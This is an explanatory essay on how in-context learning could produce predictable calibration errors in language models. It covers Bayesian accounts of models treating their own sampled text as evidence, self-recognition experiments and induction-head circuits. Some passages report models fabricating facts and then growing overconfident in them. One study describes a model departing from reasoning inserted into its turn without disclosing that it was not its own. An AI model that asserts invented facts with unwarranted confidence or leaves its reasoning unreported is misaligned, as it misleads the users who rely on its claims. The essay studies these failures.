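# How in-context learning could cause predictable errors in language model output

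## In-context learning, calibration and what makes an error predictable

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text it reads is its context window. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of documents. Even if they then freeze the weights, the model's predictions still change with the text in its context window. Researchers call this change in-context learning.

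In-context learning lets people set a model a new task by showing it a few examples, but it could also cause errors. A network may respond too strongly or too weakly to something in its context. If it always errs in the same direction, an outside observer who can see the context could predict the mistake while the model is still writing. Four kinds of mechanism might produce such mistakes: inference that treats the model's own output as evidence, circuits that copy too readily, a learning algorithm inside the network that runs imperfectly, and separate machinery that sets the model's confidence.

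### From context to next token

When a language model generates text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling routine draws one token, and the program adds it to the context and runs the network again. After the first step, the model is continuing text that it partly wrote. Sampling at temperature 1 draws tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities. Many applications use a lower temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, or exclude unlikely tokens altogether.

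The standard demonstration of in-context learning is a few-shot prompt, a list of solved examples with an unsolved one at the end:

> Sales rose 5% in Finland. → Positive
> The plant will close in May. → Negative
> Orders doubled over the summer. →

When the examples in a prompt are labelled by sentiment and the new input is favourable, a good model puts most of its probability on "Positive". If the examples are instead general news stories with labels like "Finance" and "Sport", the same weights do topic classification. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, such a prompt shows the model what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed, the layout, and the mapping from input to answer. In the experiments it describes, on twelve models up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, randomising the answers in the examples barely reduced accuracy, while replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences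 lowered it by up to 16 percentage points. Those models are old now, and even GPT-3 could learn an arbitrary mapping, such as sports to animals, when the examples used one. Still, a model can overreact to one cue in its context while neglecting another.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position carries a long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer as

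$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $h'$ is the stream just after the attention step. The attention term is a sum over attention heads. Each head compares the current position with the ones before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and moves a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current stream. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there; much factual recall seems to happen in it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

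Earlier text can therefore reach the current prediction only through attention heads. Any mechanism for in-context error must involve them, even if a later MLP layer produces the error.

### Calibration, and errors with a direction

A forecaster is calibrated when the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. For a language model, the event might be that the next token is "Positive", or that a whole answer is right. Calibration differs from skill. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) observe in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor that always gives the overall average is calibrated but can be very inaccurate.

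The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap between average probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model labels 1,000 headlines, and in half of them the label it favours is also the label of the last example in the prompt (the figures are invented):

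| Probability given | Same label as last example? | Predictions | Correct | Frequency | Frequency minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | no | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | yes | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | no | 300 | 270 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.90 | yes | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Without the second column, the 0.60 bin appears perfectly calibrated, with 240 correct out of 400, while confidence in the 0.90 bin is ten points too high, with 480 correct out of 600. The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. With the second column included, the 0.60 bin shows two ten-point errors that cancel. Across all cases where the label repeats, the model's average confidence is 0.78 and it is right 62% of the time, a gap of −0.16. Where the label does not repeat, the gap is +0.04.

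That −0.16 is a predictable error: a nonzero average of outcome minus probability, given some feature of the context. In symbols, let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let $p(x)$ be the model's probability in context $x$, and let $c(x)$ be a function that picks out the feature. There is a predictable error when

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,(y - p(x))] \neq 0.$$

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), a second paper by an overlapping group, studies the same quantity. Multicalibration requires the average to stay near zero for every $c$ in some chosen class. It began as a fairness condition, in which $c$ picks out a group of people.

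An error is predictable only if a feature visible before the outcome indicates which direction the error will take. Not every error meets this condition. If a model gives heads a 50% probability on a fair coin, its forecast will be too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, but nobody can say in advance which will happen.

Besides missing errors that cancel out, ECE can change sharply when the predicted probabilities barely change. For example, a predictor that gives 0.5 to every item in a set where half come true has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives 0.501 to the items that come true and 0.499 to the rest, and each distinct probability gets its own bin, the ECE rises to about 0.5. Smoothed versions of the measure avoid this problem, and some of the studies below use one.

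### Why training should remove these errors

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuitive example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. For a yes-or-no event with a true frequency of 0.6, the expected loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.696 at a stated probability of 0.7 and 0.673 at 0.6. Training that has gone well should already have made such a simple adjustment.

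The same reasoning covers any feature of the context. The algebra is shortest for squared loss. Add a correction $\beta c(x)$ to the probability and the expected loss changes by

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - p(x))] + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)^2].$$

If the first average isn't zero, a small enough $\beta$ of the right sign makes the total negative, so correcting a predictable error can reduce the loss. In the table, lowering the probability by 0.16 whenever the label repeats cuts the squared loss by 0.0128 per prediction. The multicalibration paper extends its results to log loss and to any other proper loss, meaning one that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability.

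*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the argument to one simple correction, which scales every probability above a threshold by the same factor. The amount of miscalibration equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so it has to be zero at a local minimum. A model can be far from the best possible predictor and still have no miscalibration by this measure, as long as this one correction wouldn't help. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much.

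There is good evidence that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put five worked examples in each prompt, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some under a billion parameters. Since every prompt was few-shot, the result is reassuring about in-context learning in general. But it doesn't rule out errors like the one in the table, because the calibration curves average over the questions in a dataset and don't split them by what the examples in the prompt contained.

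### Where errors can survive

The argument works only if the network can compute the correction. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve. In their example, one class is spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and the other over −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap, and 1 above 1. No S-shaped curve can match these steps, so even the best fit is badly calibrated. Large networks are far more flexible. By the multicalibration theorem, a loss-minimising network of $n$ nodes has no large predictable error on any feature that a network of $k$ nodes can compute, except at a limited number of sizes $n$. This is because correcting such an error would take roughly $k$ extra nodes and substantially reduce the loss, and a loss between 0 and 1 can't keep falling substantially at every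 increase in size. But the theorem concerns the best network of a given size, and doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find it.

Language models face an additional difficulty because they commit to an answer token by token. To lower its confidence in "Paris", a model has to change the probability of the first token, before it has given any answer, so it needs an estimate of what it will output. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to each of several models to predict the distribution of that model's final answers from the question alone. Where this prediction was easy, the model tended to be well calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step through maths problems, which makes the final answer hard to predict, they were poorly calibrated, in the direction of underconfidence. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was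 almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the model's answers.

Finite training can also cause errors, because low loss on the training text does not guarantee low loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers, which fitted small datasets exactly. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that the two losses stay close. On these figures, rare features look like a bigger problem to me than overfitting.

 

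Correcting an error reduces squared loss by how often the error occurs times the square of its size. Fixing a 20-percentage-point error that occurs in one context in a million reduces the loss by 0.00000004, so training could easily leave it in place.

All of this holds on average over text like the training data. An important exception is self-generated text, the tokens a model sampled and then reads back as context. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this in base models from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the opening of a human text, let it write up to 1,024 tokens, and tracked its entropy at each step, which is its average log loss on its own samples. They compared this with its log loss on the human continuation, which the entropy should match. On human text the loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the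 text went on, while the entropy of the generated text kept climbing. Someone who knows only how far along the generated text is can therefore predict that the model's probabilities are too spread out, and that they become more so as the text gets longer.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the drift in GPT-2. Cao and colleagues propose an explanation for why it persists. Human language has a long tail of rare words and ideas, and a model must give each of them some probability. Eventually it samples one it barely saw in training, which disrupts its later predictions. Larger models still encounter new rare cases, so the error falls very slowly with scale. It shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 on stories and encyclopedia text, and to the power −0.3 on code, which has a thinner tail. At an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction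 would require ten billion times the data. The study's models date from 2024 or before, so applying its scaling law to newer base models is an extrapolation, but such slow improvement gives little reason to expect that the drift has disappeared.

The argument no longer applies after post-training, because reinforcement learning and preference tuning do not minimise a proper loss. Many of the tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident.

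### Wrong about the text, wrong about the world

People who use a model mostly care whether what it writes is true, but a model can predict text very well while writing falsehoods. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski says that if a prompt contains spelling mistakes, GPT-3 will "intentionally" make more of them. He expects it to continue reasoning mistakes too, to some extent, though this is a conjecture and he offers no measurement. Suppose that writers who have misspelled three words misspell the next hard one 30% of the time. A model that gives the misspelling a 30% probability is then predicting correctly, even though its output is worse than it could have been. Demski attributes the worse output to GPT-3's training objective, which was to imitate people rather than to give the most useful response.

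Log loss rewards a language model for making more mistakes after earlier mistakes. This increase therefore shows a fault in the model's predictions only if it is larger than the increase in comparable human writing.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a related result, a lower bound on how often a calibrated model generates false facts. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, are arbitrary because nothing else in the training data determines them. When a biography calls for that birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so the sampled date is probably wrong even though each probability can be reasonable. The lower bound applies to facts that tend to appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false statements about facts that appear more often,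 or about systematic matters such as arithmetic.

When a model's text is sampled from its own probabilities at temperature 1, the difference between whether a token is drawn and the probability the model gave it averages zero by construction, even if the text is absurd. A test for predictable error in self-generated text therefore needs an outcome set by an outside standard, such as what a person would have written next, whether the answer is correct, or whether the code runs.

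Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they ask what would count as failure for a deployed predictor. A system's base objective is whatever its training optimised. For GPT-3 that might be "predict the next word", "predict the next word of typical internet text from 2019", or "predict the next word of a random sample from this exact dataset". The last describes the training most faithfully, but it leaves performance undefined on any prompt outside the dataset, which would make failure in deployment impossible by definition. Some researchers would instead ask why anyone should expect training to produce the predictor they wanted rather than some other. For calibration, at least, an evaluator has to name the reference distribution, because a model can be well calibrated on one body of text and poorly calibrated on another.

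### What a mechanistic explanation has to supply

A table like the one above can show that an error exists, but not what inside the network produces it or whether it will persist when the prompts change. Explaining those things requires naming a component, describing the computation it performs, deriving the sign of the error from that computation, and identifying an intervention that removes the error. For example, an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier match of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If the head promotes repeats too strongly, repeated tokens should get too much probability, and weakening the head should remove the error. A good explanation also includes why training left the error there, by identifying which of the gaps just described it belongs to.

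The main tools, as Barez and colleagues describe them, are these:

- Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measures what changes in the model's output.
- Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another, say from a prompt with the feature into a prompt without it. If the behaviour comes along with the values, those values help cause it.
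- The logit lens passes the residual stream of a middle layer through the model's output matrix. It gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if computation stopped there.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the internal activations, such as whether the answer under way is wrong.

The first two methods intervene on the computation, while the other two only read from it. A probe can therefore flag an error without explaining it, because later layers may never use the property it detects. How well probes flag errors in practice is a separate empirical question.

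Interventions can also mislead. Networks often have several routes to the same behaviour, so removing one component may change little because another takes over. By the survey's estimate, an identified circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain. An ablation can also close a calibration gap by damaging the model. If the damaged model always gives each label its average frequency, it is perfectly calibrated but useless. An intervention supports an explanation only if it lowers log loss in contexts that have the feature and leaves it about the same in contexts that don't.

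## The view that models treat their own text as evidence

One explanation of predictable errors assumes that in-context learning is a kind of inference. A document's author, topic and format shape all of its sentences. A reader who works these out from the opening lines can predict the rest better, and next-token training rewards a network for doing the same. According to this explanation, the network also treats opening lines it wrote itself as evidence about the author, topic and format.

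### In-context learning as inference about a source

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their setup each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which covers things like its topic, its layout and how one item leads to the next, and the concept determines how probable each sequence of tokens is. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly predicts by averaging over concepts:

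$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

The weights in the average come from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\propto p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)$$

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Short biographies often go from a name to a nationality, so each line is evidence for the biography concept. If, for illustration, each line is five times as probable under that concept as under a rival, two lines multiply the odds by 25 and ten lines by almost ten million. The probability of a concept $\theta$ given the prompt, $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$, can be called the model's belief, meaning only the probability that its predictions imply.

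A list like this is unusual text because real biographies go on to an occupation, not to another person, so the joins between examples add noise. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable answer still converges on the best one as examples accumulate, provided that each example does more to distinguish the true concept from the alternatives than the joins do to obscure it. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in training. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic documents with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned in context, and this ability depended on the data having that hidden structure.

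The account can explain why random labels in a few-shot prompt barely hurt accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab post argues that scrambling the labels removes only one of several clues to the task. The account less easily explains how GPT-3 learned to map sports to animals, since hardly any training document does that. The post suggests that a model could combine simpler concepts, such as copying and swapping, but leaves the question open.

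### Training text carries news, sampled text does not

In these experiments, the examples all came from outside the model. In *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist considers what happens with text the model has sampled. Suppose a document begins with its author saying that she is a physics professor at Princeton and that the Neural Pseudospectral Method is the state of the art in her field. (The method and the field are made up.) A reader who has never heard of the method can still conclude that she will keep writing as though it is the best available, and that it probably is.

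Both conclusions help the network predict the rest of the document. Pretraining text contains many such passages about things the network has only partly learned, so training should teach it to update on new claims wherever they appear. When the model samples the same sentence itself, no physicist wrote it. If the model hadn't already learned the fact, it made the fact up, and on this account it then treats the invention as information from someone in a position to know.

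nostalgebraist thinks post-training makes this worse. Instruction tuning pushes a model toward text that an ideal expert might write, and a reader should update most on claims from an expert. Experts also seldom write "wait, I had that wrong", so the model has little reason to predict a correction. This would help explain why chat models are overconfident and slow to revise their opinions. The post offers no measurements, and it names another cause as well. To train a model to say "I don't know", an annotator has to find out what the model knows in addition to what is true, which is harder than writing a correct answer.

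A commenter asked whether the argument is only that good writing rarely contains corrections. That would be a weaker claim. A model might keep praising the method because published authors stay consistent, even while its internal estimate of the method stays low. The later text would stick to the earlier claim, which is lock-in, without the model becoming more confident that the claim is true. For example, a model predicting the text of a stubborn author who is often wrong should show lock-in without overconfidence.

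Another reader pointed out that the professor may be promoting her own work, and nostalgebraist accepted this as a flaw in the example. The objection also shows that the size of the error depends on how much reliability the model assigns to the apparent author.

### Actions and observations

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues had already formalized the problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out the prize's location.

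After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. If the model instead chooses the box by sampling from its own predictions, it picks each box with probability one half. It then conditions on its choice as it would on the expert's and again predicts a prize with certainty, but it is right only half the time.

The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it revealed the location. The model's choice didn't. Causal inference marks this difference with the do-operator, where $do(a)$ means that someone set the action $a$ without knowing the hidden fact $\theta$. If $o$ is what the agent then observes, the two updates are

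$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

They differ only in the term $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence from the action itself. An agent can learn about $\theta$ from the consequences of its action, but it should not treat having taken the action as evidence about $\theta$.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the model imitates pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model treats its own pulls as evidence, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best, relative to any one other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, that result multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds still double after a losing pull. In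 two of three sample runs, the model settled on a bad arm, and in one of these it pulled the same arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the simulation treated the pulls as interventions, all three runs settled on the best arm. Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains these results.

In a conversation, the user's tokens are observations and the model's tokens are actions. By this argument, a sequence model that handles both in the same way will produce delusions, because it treats its own text as evidence about hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the user's text determines those facts, and a lot when the text is vague and the model can't get more information. An outside observer could therefore predict that overconfidence should be worst after underspecified questions with no later feedback.

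The proposed remedy is "counterfactual teaching". The model samples its own action, the action stays in the context, and training penalizes the model for giving low probability to the action the expert would have taken. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to whatever situation the model's actions have led to. A fixed archive of human writing doesn't contain such responses, so a bigger network or a bigger archive would not remove the error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same problem in predictive models generally. A person can turn a model that predicts a grandmaster's chess moves into a player by making the moves it predicts, but an agent built this way is usually less capable than the expert it imitates.

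### An author who is right 90% of the time

The prize-or-frog expert never errs. A less extreme case shows how the error depends on the author. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and it assumes that the text in its context comes from an author who is right 90% of the time. The probability that it writes A is the probability that such an author would:

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$$

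Having written A, the model applies Bayes' rule to its own answer and arrives at a belief in A of 0.54/0.58, or 93%. If it writes B, its belief in B becomes 0.36/0.42, or 86%. Assume also that the original 60/40 belief was calibrated, and that what the model happened to sample tells us nothing more about the truth:

| Answer written | Probability of writing it | Belief in it afterwards | How often it is right |
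|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The model's average belief in A is still 60%, because 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 = 0.60. It therefore satisfies the martingale property, which means its predictions do not shift on average when it conditions on its own samples. Every update also follows Bayes' rule. Yet the model is 90% confident in what it wrote and right about 52% of the time, so anyone who sees it commit to an answer on a question like this can predict that its confidence will exceed its accuracy.

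So this account predicts lock-in and overconfidence, but no average drift toward A or B. A coherent Bayesian model can fail in this way because coherence only requires its beliefs to be consistent with each other, and here they all rest on a false premise about who wrote the text. A model could pass a martingale test and still make these errors. If later steps build on a wrong answer, the mistake could also raise their error rate, an effect known as self-conditioning.

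The balance around 60% depends on sampling at temperature 1. If the software always took the most likely answer, it would write A every time, and the probability the model assigns to A would rise from 60% to 93% while its accuracy stayed at 60%.

The model's average confidence in the written answer always equals the reliability it assumes the author has. If it assumes the author is right 70% of the time, its confidence averages 70%, but its accuracy is 51%. If it assumes a perfect author, confidence is 100% and accuracy is 52%. The gap disappears if it assumes the author is right half the time. This arithmetic underlies nostalgebraist's point about experts. The gap also shrinks when the model's initial prediction is better informed. If the model initially gives A a 95% probability and assumes the author is right 90% of the time, confidence exceeds accuracy by only about 8 percentage points.

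Pretraining wouldn't correct any of this, because an estimate of 93% is right when a person with that record wrote the answer. Lowering the estimate would increase the loss on human text.

The available evidence on base models doesn't obviously fit this view. Cao and colleagues found that base models' next-token probabilities become more spread out as the models continue their own text, which looks like falling confidence. But this measure covers whatever word comes next, while the example tracks belief in one fixed claim, so a model could become surer of the claim while becoming less sure of its next word.

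### How belief moves as context accumulates

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that something like a belief changes with context in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave chat models up to 128 answered questions before a new one. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the supplied answers fitted a personality that the models normally reject, such as a narcissist's. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream. They computed the vectors from the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts.

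They modelled the log-odds of the personality $c$ against its absence $c'$ as

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting value, $m$ the strength of steering and $N$ the number of examples, with $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ as fitted constants. On the Bayesian reading, examples add evidence and steering changes the prior. Turning log-odds into probabilities gives an S-shaped curve: the first examples change little, then behaviour switches quickly, then it levels off. Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ (invented values). The model crosses 50% at 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds brings the crossing down to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 pushes it up to 36.

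The fitted curves' predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results, and the predicted crossing points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with checks on two other models of similar size. All three models are from 2024.

The examples were formatted as earlier exchanges between a user and the assistant, so the models were updating on answers that appeared in their own turns but that they had not written. This fits the view that a model treats the assistant's text as evidence about who is speaking. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because Bigelow and colleagues tested which personality a model adopts, not what it treats as true about the world, and did not use self-generated text. An S-curve with four adjustable constants can also fit processes unrelated to Bayes' rule. A strict Bayesian who treated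 the examples as independent would gain the same amount of evidence from each, whereas the fitted model needs $\alpha$ to discount the later ones. The fitted model also matches averages better than individual responses and covers only concepts with two values. In one other small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### What could record who wrote a passage

To make the correction that Ortega and colleagues describe, a network would need an internal variable that marks text as its own, and later layers that use that variable to discount the claims in the text. Chat formats supply this information with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that models infer who said what from content as well as structure, and that linear probes can read the role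 a model has assigned.

Researchers have also tested whether models recognise their own writing. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model single texts and asked whether it had written them. It was right 52–66% of the time across four datasets, while the base model was at chance. They then found a direction in the residual stream that, with enough steering in the middle layers, made the model claim or deny having written essentially any text. But when the texts were equal in length, the model could hardly tell its own writing from that of other chat models, so the direction may track whether a text reads like a chatbot's. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), linear classifiers on internal activations separated models' summaries of news articles from people's summaries, but a similar doubt applies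 to that result.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how five chat models, with between 27 and 72 billion parameters, processed their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy, meaning it was more certain of the next token, on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap. In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap first appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. Preference tuning extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened it.

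Part of the cause seems to be an internal representation of surprise, which tracks how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. Steering activations toward low surprise lowered the entropy of the output, and steering toward high surprise raised it. A model mostly samples tokens to which it assigned high probability, so low surprise is an indirect sign that it wrote the text. G. and Lindsey leave open how else a model might recognize its own text, and they note that they used simple prompts and models far less capable than frontier models.

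This signal makes a model more certain after its own text. With the correction, its belief in A would stay at 60% after it wrote A. The result doesn't directly support the account either, because a model that has already selected what to say may predict its next words with high certainty for that reason alone.

Explicit judgements about authorship use a different mechanism. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had supplied the opening of its answer, the model compared that opening with a topic it had stored while processing the question. Replacing the stored values reversed the judgement, and the surprise representation played no part in it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when the experimenter forced a random word into a model's answer, the model usually described the word as unintended. It described the word as intended if the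 experimenter had also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the word appeared.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems by inserting text into the assistant's turn. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of insertions that went against its stable preferences and never flagged its own text. The strongest prompting raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%. Some of the cues were superficial, such as a mismatch in style or leftover formatting tags. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a transcript as its own if it was successful.

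Variables that track authorship therefore exist, at least in post-trained models, and some of them affect behaviour. None of these experiments changed such a variable and then measured the probability the model assigned to a claim it had written. A direct test would take a question on which a model gives one answer a 60% probability, have the model write that answer, and then steer the authorship variable. If the account is right and the network can use that variable to discount its own claims, marking the answer more strongly as the model's own should bring the probability back toward 60%.

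### When a model's own text is informative

The argument depends on the assumption that sampled text gives a model no new information. nostalgebraist qualifies this in a footnote, because written reasoning can help a model use information it has learned but doesn't always apply. Each forward pass does a fixed amount of computation, so writing out a page of algebra lets the model do much more. A model might initially assign 60% probability to answer A and 40% to B, then work through the problem and write A. If answers reached this way are right 95% of the time, the model should treat the written answer as strong evidence for A rather than disregard it as its own action.

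In the worked example, the gap is the reliability the model assumes its text has minus the accuracy it achieves. A model that assumes 90% reliability but is right 95% of the time is underconfident. The account therefore predicts overconfidence mainly for claims the model could not have worked out, such as an obscure person's birthday, and much less for claims it derived step by step.

Post-training can also teach a model to revise what it has written. nostalgebraist's prediction holds only if training gives no clear signal against the behaviour. A commenter on the post offered a counterexample from o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In a published sample of its reasoning, o1 begins a sentence that requires a fact it hasn't yet derived, then stops to derive it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers puts a model's own mistakes into its context and rewards it for still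 reaching the right answer. This resembles counterfactual teaching, although the reward comes from a checker rather than an expert.

Current models are not bound by the text in their own turn. When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's preference, the model moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, often without reporting that the text was not its own. The model had expressed these preferences consistently across seven rewordings of the question, so it had a stable answer to return to. It has no such answer for a birthday it invented, and training on mathematics and code may do little to make it treat the date as unreliable.

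## The view that copying circuits repeat too readily

Induction heads promote whatever followed an earlier match to the current text. If they do this too strongly, a phrase that has appeared twice will tend to appear a third time, and an observer could predict the error by counting matches. This mechanism is simpler than one in which the model treats its own text as evidence about an author, which should make the model surer of its claims even when it words them differently. Induction heads would respond only to the words.

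### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter is a token, the obvious next token is C. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce that prediction.

The first is a previous-token head in an early layer. At each position it copies the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream, so the vector at C then includes the information "preceded by B". The second is the induction head, in a later layer. Like any attention head, it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. At the final B, the query encodes B and matches the key at C, which encodes "preceded by B". The head therefore puts most of its attention on C and copies C's identity into the current position's stream, which raises the score of C in the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this K-composition, because the early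 head's output affects the later head through its key. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) similarly divides any head into a query-key circuit, which determines where information comes from, and an output-value circuit, which determines what the head writes.

Induction heads are easy to find because none of these steps depends on what the tokens mean. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a common test in which a model reads a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token just after its first occurrence. A head with a score near 1 puts almost all of its attention from the second copy on those tokens.

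*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that induction heads matter for in-context learning. It reports that the heads form during a short stretch of training, and that the ability to learn from context improves sharply in the same stretch. The evidence for the link is causal in small models made only of attention layers, but correlational in larger models with MLP layers, where something else that formed at the same time could have caused the improvement.

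Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, have since studied this transition in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced every attention head with its average behaviour over a corpus, which discards anything specific to the current text. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged. Around the onset of induction it began to raise the loss, and the increase then grew. Context-specific attention therefore starts to matter at about the time induction appears, even in a fairly large model. But because the experiment replaced all the heads at once, it can't show that induction heads in particular are responsible.

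### Combining long and short matches

In real text, the current context rarely has just one clear earlier match. For example, the last two tokens may have occurred together once before, while the last token alone has occurred ten times with different successors. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out how an induction circuit can combine the evidence from such matches. They studied sequences in which the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens. The rule for this dependence changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from context.

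In their construction, $k$ heads in the first layer copy the preceding $k$ tokens into each position. One head in the second layer then scores every earlier position by how many of its preceding tokens agree with the current ones. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so each additional matching token multiplies the weight. The predicted probability of a token $m$ is

$$P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{M}e^{\beta_M}N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{M}e^{\beta_M}N_M}$$

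where $M$ is a pattern of agreement (say, the last token matches but the one before it doesn't), $N_M$ counts the earlier positions with that pattern, and $N_M(m)$ counts those where the next token was $m$. The constant $\beta_M$ adds up a weight for each matching token. The $e^{\kappa}$ term comes from attention to a marker at the start of the sequence. It gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ a small head start, so that tokens not yet seen keep some probability.

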